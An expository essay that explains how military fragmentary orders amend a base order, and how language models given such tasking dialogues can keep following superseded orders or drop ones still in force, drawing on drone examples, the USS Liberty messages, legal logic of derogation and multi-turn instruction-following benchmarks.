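# Tracking amended and superseded orders in long tasking dialogues with language models

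## How military orders are amended and how a language model receives them

Commanders usually open an operation with one full order and then change it by short messages while the operation runs, for example to correct a grid reference, swap one task for another, or withdraw part of the order. A language model can receive the same messages in a conversation and act on them, for instance by directing a drone or drafting instructions for a unit. A tasking dialogue is the sequence of messages that gives the model its mission and then changes it. Orders that still bind at a given point in the dialogue are in force, and those that a later message has amended, replaced or cancelled are superseded. The model must act only on the orders in force.

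Armies have long amended orders on paper and by radio, and the way they write these amendments explains much of why tracking them is awkward for a language model.

### The base order and the warning order

The base order is the first full order, which later messages change. Army staffs also use the phrase more narrowly, for the main text of an order without its attachments. A full base order has five paragraphs under fixed headings. In the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the headings are situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. In NATO's *Formats for Orders and Designation of Timings, Locations and Boundaries* (2000), the fourth is administration and logistics, and the rest are the same. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) superseded the 2014 manual's appendix containing these formats. The vocabulary is still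 in use. For example, Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, writes for junior leaders who plan from the same kinds of order.

The situation paragraph describes enemy and friendly forces and any units that join or leave the command. The mission paragraph states the task and its purpose in full; under the NATO format, a writer may not split it into sub-paragraphs or fill it with "No change". The execution paragraph explains how the commander intends the operation to run, lists each unit's tasks, and gives the coordinating instructions that apply to two or more units, such as boundaries, timings and reports. The sustainment paragraph covers supply, transport and medical care. The command and signal paragraph covers who commands, from where, and with which radio procedures and code words. Detail goes into annexes, which can be divided into appendices, then tabs,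 then exhibits. In the U.S. Army manual's example, page number C-5-B-2-3 is the third page of exhibit 2 to tab B to appendix 5 to annex C.

Even at that length, the base order does not contain every instruction a unit must follow. Units also have standing operating procedures, which are fixed routines for things like evacuating casualties or reacting to enemy contact. According to *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual for battalion task forces, these procedures have the same authority as combat orders. Order writers refer to them rather than repeat them.

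A warning order often precedes the base order so that subordinates can start preparing. NATO staffs send it as early as they can and supply any missing details later. According to *Classes Of Orders*, an Army training text, a warning order authorises only planning unless it specifically states otherwise. It can therefore describe a task quite fully before anyone may carry it out. If the task involves movement, the NATO format also requires a time before which nobody may move. The headquarters must send a further order before that time to give the actual timings, extend the wait, or put the troops on notice to move.

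### The fragmentary order

Once the operation is under way, most changes come as fragmentary orders (FRAGO in NATO usage, FRAGORD in recent American usage), which are short orders that state only what has changed from an earlier one. *Combat Orders* describes warning orders and fragmentary orders as the normal means of communicating in combat, so for much of an operation people are amending a full order they have already read.

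In the NATO format, the sender keeps all five headings and writes either the new information or "No Change" under each. Even the mission paragraph can read "No Change" if the mission stands. A recipient who sees all five headings knows that the whole message has arrived. *Combat Orders*, however, prescribes no fixed format, and over the radio the sender mentions only the parts that have changed. A recipient who hears nothing about the reporting schedule then has to assume that it stands, though the sender may have mentioned a change that was lost in transmission.

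Fragmentary orders save a lot of time for anyone who already holds the base order. Perez notes that officers get four to eight hours for planning exercises in Army schools, but may have only one to two hours after a fragmentary order in the field, when they are short of sleep and have an incomplete picture of the enemy. In one of Perez's examples, a commander tells the platoon leaders only that the company will conduct a movement to contact with two platoons forward and one back. Because the platoon leaders already know the company's standing procedures for that manoeuvre, this one sentence gives each of them an initial plan and three rehearsals to run.

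Because fragmentary orders are so brief, each recipient has to rebuild the full set of orders in force by taking the base order and applying every later change in sequence. The Army's example of a correctly named fragmentary order is "FRAGORD 11 to OPORD 3411", where OPORD stands for operation order. The name identifies the parent order and the change's place in the series, so a recipient who holds numbers 9 and 11 can tell that number 10 is missing. A newcomer who wants to know which orders are in force after FRAGORD 11 may have to read twelve documents, the base order and eleven changes.

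Several things complicate the rebuilding. A fragmentary order can activate a branch or a sequel, which are contingency options and follow-on operations that planners prepared earlier, so text already in the plan becomes binding. When time is too short for a fuller order, it can also assign a new mission with no direct link to the order in force. An order normally takes effect at the date and time in its heading, but the execution paragraph can set a different time for any part of it, so the latest message to arrive may not be the latest to take effect. Commanders in a great hurry give orders by voice, which according to the U.S. Army manual is fast but prone to leave important information overlooked or misunderstood. They usually confirm these orders later with a written fragmentary order, so for a while two versions exist.

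Armies amend their own manuals differently from orders, by removing the old text. The second change to the 2014 Army manual directs holders to replace pages 9-1 to 9-46 with new ones, and NATO's covering letter for its 2000 edition directs staffs to destroy the previous edition. Once they have done so, nobody can follow the old text by mistake. A fragmentary order leaves the base order in the folder with its old wording, and only the reader's knowledge of the change (or a pencil line) keeps anyone from acting on that wording.

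### What reaches the model

A language model reads an order and its later amendments in sequence and cannot mark the changes on the original. It works from its context window, which is the text it can read at one time when it produces an answer. Each time a message arrives, the software around the model usually supplies the whole conversation again, in order: the developer's standing instructions, every message from the commander, every reply from the model, and any data from tools, such as a drone's position reports. The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. It keeps no separate list of its tasks between answers unless the developers build one.

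Labels in the context window mark who wrote each message, and the position of each message shows the sequence, but nothing marks whether an order is still in force. When a commander cancels an order, the software adds the cancellation at the bottom and leaves the original text in place. The model can still draw on the superseded order, because its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight when computing the next one. Training can teach a model to discount an order when a cancellation follows it, but the format does not guarantee this, and the learned behaviour can succeed in one conversation and fail in another. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and can list the orders in force there. They generate that list in the same way as the rest of their text, so it can contain the same mistakes.

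A base order with a dozen changes usually fits easily in the context windows of the leading models, which hold hundreds of thousands of words. But repeated references to an order accumulate in the dialogue. Suppose a drone is ordered to watch a bridge for an hour and report every 15 minutes. By the end of the hour, the dialogue contains the order and four reports from the model, all naming that bridge. If the commander then switches the drone to another bridge, the new name appears only once.

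The model also lacks most of what makes it safe to shorten a fragmentary order. Perez's platoon leaders have rehearsed their company's procedures and carry maps and reference sheets they made themselves. A model has only its general training and the text in its context window. Unless that text includes the unit's standing procedures, the model will interpret "two up, one back" as the phrase is usually used in its training data, without the three rehearsals this company associates with it.

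### A surveillance flight

A small example shows how quickly the details to track accumulate. A language model directs an unarmed surveillance drone, and the commander gives it this base order: watch Bridge A and Road B, stay above 300 metres, report every 15 minutes, and do not cross the river. Four messages follow during the flight.

1. Watch Bridge C instead of Bridge A.
2. Drop the reporting schedule and report only on contact.
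3. Flight below 300 metres is allowed north of the road.
4. "Cancel my last."

| After | Watch | Altitude | Reports | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base order | Bridge A and Road B | Above 300 metres everywhere | Every 15 minutes | Do not cross |
| Message 1 | Bridge C and Road B | Above 300 metres everywhere | Every 15 minutes | Do not cross |
| Message 2 | Bridge C and Road B | Above 300 metres everywhere | Only on contact | Do not cross |
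| Message 3 | Bridge C and Road B | Above 300 metres, but lower flight allowed north of Road B | Only on contact | Do not cross |
| Message 4 | Bridge C and Road B | Above 300 metres everywhere | Only on contact | Do not cross |

None of the four messages makes sense alone. Message 1 replaces half of a task and doesn't mention the other half, so the order to watch Road B still applies but appears only in the base order. Message 3 adds an exception to the altitude rule, and its phrase "the road" is clear only to a reader who remembers which road the base order named. Message 4 has no content of its own. The table shows its most natural reading, that it withdraws message 3 and restores the full altitude rule, but the wording leaves unclear how much the commander meant to cancel. A sender who had to fill in the execution paragraph of a formal fragmentary order would probably have written out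 the altitude rule, which would have removed the doubt.

The last row of the table combines entries from the base order, message 1 and message 2, so no single message in the dialogue matches it. Message 4 cancelled message 3. The ban on crossing the river has not changed, and the commander stated it only once, in the oldest text in the context window.

A model can fail in two basic ways. In a persistence failure, it stops following an order that is still in force, as when the drone moves to Bridge C and no longer watches Road B. In a relapse, it carries out an order that has been superseded, as when the drone goes back to Bridge A or the 15-minute reports resume. One act can be both. If the drone descends to 200 metres while north of the road after message 4, it uses a permission that the commander has withdrawn and breaks the altitude rule that has come back into force.

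A simple rule that prevents one of the two errors can cause the other. A model that obeys every order it has received would never drop Road B or cross the river, so it would have no persistence failures, but after message 1 it would be watching both bridges. A model that obeys only the newest message would never return to Bridge A, but after message 1 it would drop the road, the altitude rule, the reports and the river. Each model would get a perfect score on a test that checks only for the error it avoids. An experiment therefore has to check for both errors before its result can count as evidence that a model tracks which orders are in force.

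## Deciding which orders are in force after a change

To score persistence failures and relapses, an examiner needs an answer key that correctly lists the orders in force after each message. The key is easy to write for most messages, but for some, two careful officers would write different keys. Marking a model wrong for disagreeing with one of them would be unfair.

### The kinds of change

Varshney and Yadav (2026) give a compact notation for such a key in *StateWise*. They designed it for chat assistants that have to follow changing format rules, such as a word limit, but it also works for orders. After message t, the state is S_t = (A_t, R_t), where A_t is the set of orders in force and R_t is the set of superseded orders. A program computes both sets from the list of changes, regardless of the model's replies.

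Their scheme lets a user add, amend or revoke a rule. Military messages need a few more kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What the message does | Effect on the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gives a new order and leaves the others alone | The new order enters A_t |
| Amendment | Replaces the content of an order | The new version enters A_t and the old one moves to R_t |
| Replacement of the whole task | Puts a new task in place of the old one | All orders belonging to the old task move to R_t and the new task's orders enter A_t |
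| Full cancellation | Withdraws an order and puts nothing in its place | The order moves to R_t |
| Partial cancellation | Withdraws part of an order or makes an exception to it | A narrower version enters A_t and the original moves to R_t |
| Suspension | Stops an order from applying for a time | The order leaves A_t, stays out of R_t, and returns when the time is up |
| Revival | Brings back a superseded order | The order moves from R_t to A_t |

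These words have other meanings elsewhere. In the US Air Force Reserve, clerks use a revocation before an order takes effect, and a modification becomes part of the original order, according to HQ RIO's *Modifications and Revocation of Reserve Orders*.

In the surveillance flight, A_0 contains five orders, counting the bridge and the road separately, and R_0 is empty. The four messages then have these effects:

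| Message | Kind of change | Enters A_t | R_t afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amendment | Watch Bridge C | Watch Bridge A |
| 2 | Amendment | Report only on contact | Watch Bridge A; report every 15 minutes |
| 3 | Partial cancellation | Above 300 metres, except north of Road B | Watch Bridge A; report every 15 minutes; above 300 metres everywhere |
| 4 | Cancellation of message 3, with revival | Above 300 metres everywhere | Watch Bridge A; report every 15 minutes; the exception north of Road B |

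A_4 is identical to A_2, but R_4 has one more entry, the withdrawn permission to fly low.

Varshney and Yadav allow only one rule of each type in A_t, so a new word limit always displaces the old one. Orders are harder to sort into types. Without the words "instead of Bridge A" in Message 1, the reader would have to guess whether the drone now had one bridge to watch or two. In *Normative Change* (2022), a survey of how logicians model changes in law, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues distinguish explicit derogation, where a new rule names the rule it removes, from implicit derogation, where the new rule is merely inconsistent with an old one. Whether orders to watch two different bridges are inconsistent depends on how far apart the bridges are. The test dialogues in *SEQUOR* (2026) avoid the problem by telling the model either to forget all earlier constraints or to keep them and add one.

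Replacing a whole task raises a similar doubt about which orders belonged to it. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long conversations, includes requests that fundamentally change the user's objective but keep some earlier instructions. If the commander sends the drone to escort a convoy instead, the ban on crossing the river probably still holds, because it seems to limit the whole flight. It is unclear whether the 300-metre rule still applies.

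The record needs a separate category for suspended orders because they are still valid, although they do not currently apply. If the commander pauses the reports until 1400 and then cancels them at 1330, nothing should resume at 1400. An officer who had filed the paused order as superseded could not show the difference between the pause and the cancellation. Orders can also lapse without any message, so a model needs to know the date to apply an order that expires after a set time. Under the Department of Defense's Manual for Courts-Martial, a general order survives a change of commander until it expires by its own terms or someone rescinds it. The National Institute of Military Justice describes a memorandum that became void after one year, or earlier if the Air Force changed the underlying manual.

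Scoring R_t also needs care, because a model's behaviour can match a superseded order without being a relapse. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, counts a relapse only if no order in force requires the same behaviour. Varshney and Yadav likewise exclude old rules that the new one implies. If the commander raises the minimum altitude from 300 to 400 metres, a drone at 450 metres satisfies both versions. Permissions are harder to score. After message 3 the drone may fly low north of the road, but it breaks no order by staying high. A program that only checked whether the drone still followed the old rule would wrongly report a relapse.

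### When a cancellation is itself cancelled

Suppose the commander cancels the 15-minute reports and then writes, "Ignore that cancellation." Most people would start reporting again. But Maranhão and colleagues describe a view in legal theory that a rule whose only content is to remove another rule has no further effect once it has done so. Cancelling it afterwards would then achieve nothing, and the reports would stay cancelled until someone ordered them again. The alternative is to treat the cancellation as if it had never happened, as courts sometimes do when they hold a rule invalid from the day it was made.

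In Varshney and Yadav's scheme, a superseded rule revives only when the user adds it again, so cancelling the rule that replaced it does not bring it back. *TRIP-Bench* puts cancelling a requirement and returning to an earlier version in one category, although the results can differ greatly. After message 1, "cancel that" could mean that the drone should watch no bridge or that it should go back to Bridge A.

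Which orders are in force after message 4 depends partly on how one recorded message 3. *Norm-system revision* treats derogation as limiting a norm's scope by registering exceptions. On that account, the altitude rule stayed in force, and removing the exception restores its full scope. But if message 3 replaced the rule with a narrower one, cancelling the narrower rule leaves no altitude rule unless the original revives. Revival is the better reading here, because otherwise withdrawing a permission would leave the drone less restricted than before. This argument doesn't settle the case of the two bridges.

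### Orders that depend on other orders

Suppose the base order had also told the drone to photograph every vehicle crossing Bridge A. Once message 1 moves the drone to Bridge C, the photography order could lapse or move to the new bridge. It should move if the commander wants a record of traffic, but it should probably lapse if the commander was waiting for one particular truck. The notation doesn't specify which should happen, since Varshney and Yadav built it for rules that stand alone, such as a word limit and a rule about capital letters, where dropping one has no effect on the other.

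An order still in force can also depend on a cancelled one for its meaning. If the commander cancels the watch on Road B after message 3, the road still marks the boundary of the low-flight exception, so deleting the old order makes the exception impossible to interpret. Maranhão and colleagues describe similar network effects in law. When legislators classed software as literary work, programmers gained writers' protections, including the right to withdraw a work from distribution. Several jurisdictions then had to remove that right for software.

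### Orders that arrive late, out of sequence or not at all

If the drone flies at 200 metres under message 3 and message 4 arrives five minutes later, the earlier flight broke no order, and the drone only has to climb. Maranhão and colleagues note that in law, too, a derogation usually takes effect from then on, and the old rule can still govern what happened earlier. An examiner should therefore compare each act with the orders in force when it took place.

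That still leaves open whether to use the orders the commander had sent or those the recipient had received. The two differed widely in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, was sailing close to the Egyptian coast. *Remember the Liberty*, published by the US National Security Agency, reprints a congressional subcommittee's account of five messages that should have moved the ship away. The ship's orders let it approach within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel. At 2230 Greenwich time on 7 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted a message raising these limits to 20 and 15 miles. At 0110 on 8 June they cancelled that message and set a limit of 100 miles. Clerks misrouted both, and three related messages from lower headquarters also arrived too late. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the ship shortly after midday Greenwich time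 and killed 34 people.

The fleet's radio broadcast then carried the messages out of sequence. The Sixth Fleet's order to stay 100 miles away went out at 1525, after the attack, and the cancelled message with the 20- and 15-mile limits followed at 2135. A crew that treated the last message to arrive as the newest order would have concluded that it could go closer again. The date and time in each message's heading would have corrected this mistake.

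A cancellation can also arrive before the order it cancels. According to NSA's official history, the Sixth Fleet had received the 100-mile order but not the earlier message it referred to, and asked for a copy. This did no harm because the new order stated the distance in full, but a message reading only "Cancel my last" would have been useless to the fleet.

Cox (2017), in *H-007-1*, a Navy history of the attack, adds that shortly before the attack the ship did receive a message telling it to act on an order it did not have. The subcommittee does not mention this message, and found that none of the five messages had arrived. Cox also reports that the head of the Israeli navy had countermanded permission to fire torpedoes, but the boat crews did not know this and fired five.

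A recipient may not treat an order as in force as soon as it arrives. An officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff had telephoned the Navy's European headquarters at 2350 on 7 June to give the 100-mile limit. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967), the headquarters did not pass it on because it accepted spoken orders to move ships only from a general or admiral, or with evidence of an official written order. It waited more than three hours for that evidence. Meanwhile, the officer believed that the new limit was on its way to the ship, but the headquarters did not yet treat it as an order.

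Military law separates whether an order exists from whether someone is to blame for breaking it. In *United States v. Dover*, an airman was charged with breaking a base rule against firearms in dormitories. Because the rule was not a general regulation, the prosecution had to prove that the airman actually knew its terms, and the court found merit in the complaint that it had not. An evaluator can apply the same distinction to a language model by computing S_t twice, once from the messages the commander sent and once from those that had reached the model. Only the second version is a fair standard for grading the model's answers, and a difference between the two shows a fault in communications.

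### Why logic does not settle a partial cancellation

Two orders can together require something that neither requires alone. Suppose a drone has the orders "watch the bridge" and "if you watch the bridge, stay south of the river." To obey both, it must stay south. If the commander then writes, "Cancel 'stay south'," there is no separate order to stay south, so one of the two original orders must be removed, and removing either is enough. Without the first order, the drone leaves the bridge and the condition no longer applies, whereas removing the second lets it keep watching and cross the river.

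In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied this problem in legal codes. According to the PhilArchive summary, they resolved ambiguous derogations by imposing a partial ordering, a ranking that can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed the idea into a general account of removing a statement from a body of statements.

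The method starts by finding every largest subset of the orders that no longer implies the unwanted statement. Write w for "watch the bridge", s for "stay south", and w → s for the conditional order. The set {w, w → s} implies s, and its largest subsets that do not are {w} and {w → s}. One can keep either subset, or only what they have in common. They have nothing in common here, so the cautious choice cancels both orders. The 1985 paper's partial meet contraction covers all these options. A selection function picks the preferred subsets, and the contraction keeps whatever they share. The logic allows {w}, {w → s} and the empty set equally, so the preference has to come from outside it.

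The usual legal tie-breakers, such as the author's rank or the date, don't help if the same commander gave both orders in one message, so a reader has to guess the purpose. Someone who cancels "stay south" is probably thinking about where the drone may fly, so they more likely mean to drop the conditional order. If the bridge has just collapsed, dropping the watch makes more sense. The commander may also have wanted only a brief exception, to follow one vehicle across the river, and neither deletion expresses that.

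Maranhão and colleagues give a legal example with the same structure. One rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil, and another puts the federal administration in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Legislators could keep only the rule about Brasília, keep only the rule about the administration, or drop both, and the text of the new rule does not determine which.

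Writing out an implied order can change the effect of later messages. Suppose a staff officer adds "stay south" to the list as a third order, which the first two already imply. The drone's duties stay the same. But if the commander then cancels the watch, the drone must still stay south, whereas under the original two orders it would have been free to cross the river. Maranhão and colleagues show that two legal codes with identical consequences can likewise have different consequences after the same amendment.

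### Errors by the model and faults in the order

An error can fairly be blamed on the model if its action violates the orders in force under every reasonable reading of the messages it has received. For example, if the commander sent messages 2 and 3 together, "Cancel my last" could mean message 3 alone or both messages. Cancelling both would bring back the 15-minute reports, so a drone that resumes them has followed one of two reasonable readings. Crossing the river would be an error, because neither reading allows it.

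Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built a benchmark in which the user states exactly what each change replaces, and each change affects one requirement and has a checkable result. In one dialogue, a user buying four bags proposes buying two instead and then rejects the idea, so the correct total remains $300. Across eight models, such rejected proposals lowered average accuracy by 8.06 percentage points compared with the same dialogues without them, and by 3.63 points compared with dialogues that contained only neutral clarifications. These losses were due to the models, since what the user wanted was clear.

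The first message about USS Liberty described the ship's operating area as "for guidance only" and allowed changes as local conditions dictated, but it also set the 20- and 15-mile limits. The Joint Chiefs' investigators thought this wording could have caused confusion. Whoever receives such an order should ask whether the limits are binding.

Models do not reliably ask a clarifying question when instructions are ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined a group of tasks with ambiguous instructions and found that no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user, even where the action might be irreversible. Some outcomes were safe only because the model happened not to act. In contrast, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found that models playing a building game asked a question on almost every trial with incomplete instructions when questions carried no penalty. They may have asked more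 often because the game offered asking as an explicit move.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave 10 points for a correct structure and deducted 10 for a wrong one and 5 for each question. A model that guesses correctly with probability p can expect 20p − 10 points. A model that asks and then builds correctly gets 5, so asking is better if p is below 0.75. If a wrong structure lost 50 points instead, asking would be better up to a p of about 0.92. In an operation, questions take up the commander's time and radio traffic can reveal a position, but the more harm a wrong guess would do, the more certain a model should be before it acts without asking.

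Answers to agents' questions also help with some failures more than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that if agents received the information they requested about unclear goals, their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points. The estimated benefit for violated constraints was limited.

While a model waits for an answer, it can often act in a way that satisfies every reading. After message 4, the drone can stay above 300 metres whichever way the commander meant the message. But it can't satisfy both readings about the reports, because one requires a report every 15 minutes and the other forbids it. The model should therefore ask specifically whether the 15-minute reports are back in force before the next one would be due.

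## Orders that still stand but are no longer followed

In a persistence failure, the model stops following a clear order that nobody has cancelled. For example, the commander forbids the drone to cross the river, nobody mentions the river again, and an hour later the drone crosses it. Most experiments on this failure use coding, arithmetic or writing tasks, where a program or a second model can check the answers.

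### Instructions spread over several messages

Models do much worse when they receive an instruction in pieces than when they receive it whole. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the difference by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into a general request and a series of details. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives a school arithmetic problem as an example. Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and the pile grows by only 12.

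A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which detail to reveal next. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. They scored each conversation by its best answer at any point, which favoured the split version because it gave the model several attempts.

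Even so, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 on complete instructions would typically score about 55. The rewording did little harm, since models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the details as a bulleted list in one message.

Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They measured aptitude, or what a model can do on a good run, as the 90th percentile of its ten scores on each instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. One successful rehearsal with a model is therefore weak evidence that it will manage the same mission next time. Setting the temperature,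 which controls randomness, to zero made answers to complete instructions far more consistent. But in the split conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

The models often gave a full answer before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between, which in a tasking dialogue would include most of the amendments. The two reasoning models in the test, which write out intermediate steps, lost about as much as the others.

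Repeating the details helped only partly. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All details as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One detail per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One detail per message, with every earlier detail repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
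| One detail per message, with all details repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o received the same list of details in the second and last rows, but scored 14 points lower when the list came at the end of a long conversation, even though the final message also stated that its earlier answers were wrong. The old attempts in the context window seem to lower performance on their own, and a reminder does not undo this effect.

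These scores are an imperfect measure of persistence failure, because a wrong final answer may come from an ignored detail or from an ordinary mistake in arithmetic or code. The conversations also begin with almost no information, whereas a base order sets out the full mission and so gives a model less reason to guess. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that models writing code followed instructions better when they received them one at a time rather than all at once, perhaps because they could make a specific revision for each. The code was no more likely to work, however.

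The 15 models are now old, but Kamath, Artzi and colleagues discussed this when they gave the paper an award, and judged that its conclusions still apply to the best models (*Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, 2026). Later experiments mostly support those conclusions. In October 2026, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* found that frontier models still did worse in changing conversations than on matched single messages, and that the loss could persist or grow as the dialogue went on. However, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

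### A user who never corrects the model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the loss is real but dispute its cause. They point out that the simulated user never corrects the model's wrong assumptions about what the user wants. It just supplies the next detail, which the model can take as approval. They also think it is reasonable for a model to offer a provisional answer, since its training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones.

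They put the argument as a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task once the task is clear, and the second is its ability to work out the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the second factor and argue that larger models cannot fix it, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That claim is too strong for the end of these conversations, when the user has supplied every detail, since models do well when they receive the same details as a list. The conversation still lacks any sign of whether the user accepted the model's earlier guesses.

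One proposed remedy is to have a second model, called the mediator, rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request and pass it to the model doing the task. The mediator follows a short list of guidelines that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions. Under one guideline, the mediator assumes that a user is not satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it.

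On four of the original six tasks, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with about 91 when the model had complete instructions. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 60.8 to 81.9, compared with 94.7. For each model, the mediator closed about three fifths of the gap between its original score and its score with complete instructions. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini only to 56.5, so most of its errors did not come from failing to find the facts.

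A simpler method, giving the model the user's details as a plain list, may work better here. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks with such a list, about ten points more than with the mediator. A plain list is enough when every message only adds information, but once the commander amends an order, a list of everything they wrote would also contain the superseded version.

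### Rules that change during the conversation

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a test in which the user adds, changes and removes rules and switches between topics. In the paper's example, the user asks for a guide to reviewing books that starts with a quotation, and then asks for exactly three bullet points. The user switches to a video-game project, then returns to the guide and asks for five bullet points instead of three. The guide must still start with a quotation, which the user last mentioned three messages earlier. Similarly, the order to watch Road B in the surveillance flight still stands after the commander changes the bridge.

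A program decides which rules are in force at each turn. It sorts them into 12 groups and, as in Varshney and Yadav's scheme, allows only one rule from each group at a time. The model fails a turn if it breaks any rule in force, and the dialogue ends after three failed turns in a row. Better models therefore face a longer and harder test.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models. Its dialogues lasted an average of 19.3 turns, and it met every rule in 14.1 of those turns. Its stability score, the share of such turns in each dialogue averaged across dialogues, was 66.40%. Gemini-3-Pro scored 60.81%, and the weakest model, Mistral-Large-3, scored 38.56%. GPT-5 satisfied 88.57% of the individual rules, so in most of its failed turns it probably broke only some of the rules in force.

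The test ends after three failed turns in a row, which lowers the stability score. A dialogue that ends at turn 19 contains at least three failed turns, so it cannot score above 84%. The ending also lowers the recovery score, which measures how often a model succeeds on the turn after a failure. GPT-5 scored only 29.09%, but a model that corrected its one earlier slip immediately and then failed three times in a row would score 33%. Failures may still cluster in EvolIF, because a rule that is difficult for the model often remains in force on the next turn.

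EvolIF also counts several kinds of error together. A failed turn may be a persistence failure, a relapse, or an unsuccessful attempt to follow a difficult rule. The models did worst on rules that require planning individual words and characters, which few military orders require.

Myung (2026) isolates the persistence failure with a simpler test in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*. The user tells the model always to answer in at most five sentences, talks about unrelated things for several turns, and then asks a question that invites a long answer, such as one about the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. When the rule and the question came in the same message, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash both complied 96% of the time. After the unrelated turns, GPT-4o complied 63% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 89%. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini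 fell from 93% to 24%.

The number of turns explains little of this. Across the models, compliance was 40% in 5-turn dialogues, 15% in 8-turn dialogues and 25% in 11-turn dialogues. Myung suggests that the content of the intervening messages matters more than their number. *SEQUOR*, however, found that compliance fell as conversations grew longer, even with a single rule, and fell much more when the user introduced several rules one after another.

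### Recall and compliance

A model may break a standing order because it has lost track of it. If so, it should be unable to state the order when asked. Testing both recall (stating the order) and compliance (acting on it) in one conversation is awkward, because asking about the order also reminds the model of it.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) test recall and compliance separately with a forked test, part of StateTrack-Bench. They copy the dialogue at a chosen point. In one copy, the user asks the model to list the rules it is under. In the other, the user makes an ordinary request that the model must answer while following the rule. Because the copies are kept separate, the recall question cannot affect the answer to the request.

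Each dialogue contains one standing rule, followed by messages on related subjects that do not repeat the rule. In one failure, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and eight turns later the model recommended $349 headphones.

The main test covered seven models at five points between turn 3 and turn 12, and produced 875 outputs. Of these, 79 were failures, and in 70 of them the model could still state the rule. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other six models failed in 32 of 750 outputs and could still state the rule in 27 of those cases. Overall success was about the same at turn 12 as at turn 3 (90.0% against 90.9%). The paper also gives scores for each type of rule, but these do not agree with the overall scores, so only the totals are safe to use. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's five category scores average 89%, while its overall score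 is 98.4%.

Even the totals overstate how often a model breaks a rule that it can recall. Zhu and Yuan counted an output as a failure if it broke the rule or did the user's latest task badly. In a separate check of 70 outputs, they scored the rule and the task separately. Thirty outputs failed, but 17 of those obeyed the rule and failed only on the task. The other 13 broke the rule, and the model could state it in only 3 of those cases. The remaining 10 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which together stated the rule only once in 20 attempts. Some of the failures to state the rule may have been refusals, since in one case Claude followed the rule but declined to state it.

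Zhu and Yuan got cleaner evidence from a longer test. They left out Gemini, used a program to check only whether the output followed the rule, and asked the recall question every time. After 50 turns, the six remaining models broke the rule in 7 of 72 outputs, and could state it in all seven cases. In five of those cases, the rule required the model to count something in its own answer, so it may have tried to comply and miscounted. A drone reads its altitude from an instrument, so it would not make that mistake with a 300-metre limit.

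When a model failed to follow a rule, reminding it of the rule restored full compliance in 53% of cases for Gemini and in 67% to 100% of cases for the other models. However, an outdated reminder can make a model follow a withdrawn rule.

### Pressure from later requests

Later requests can lead a model to break an order it still remembers. Kruthof (2026) tested this with 38 research briefs in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (first titled *Models Recall What They Violate*). Each brief set five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget, and the model had to write a research proposal within them. The user then asked for improvements over several turns, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component", without lifting any constraint. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate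 the brief.

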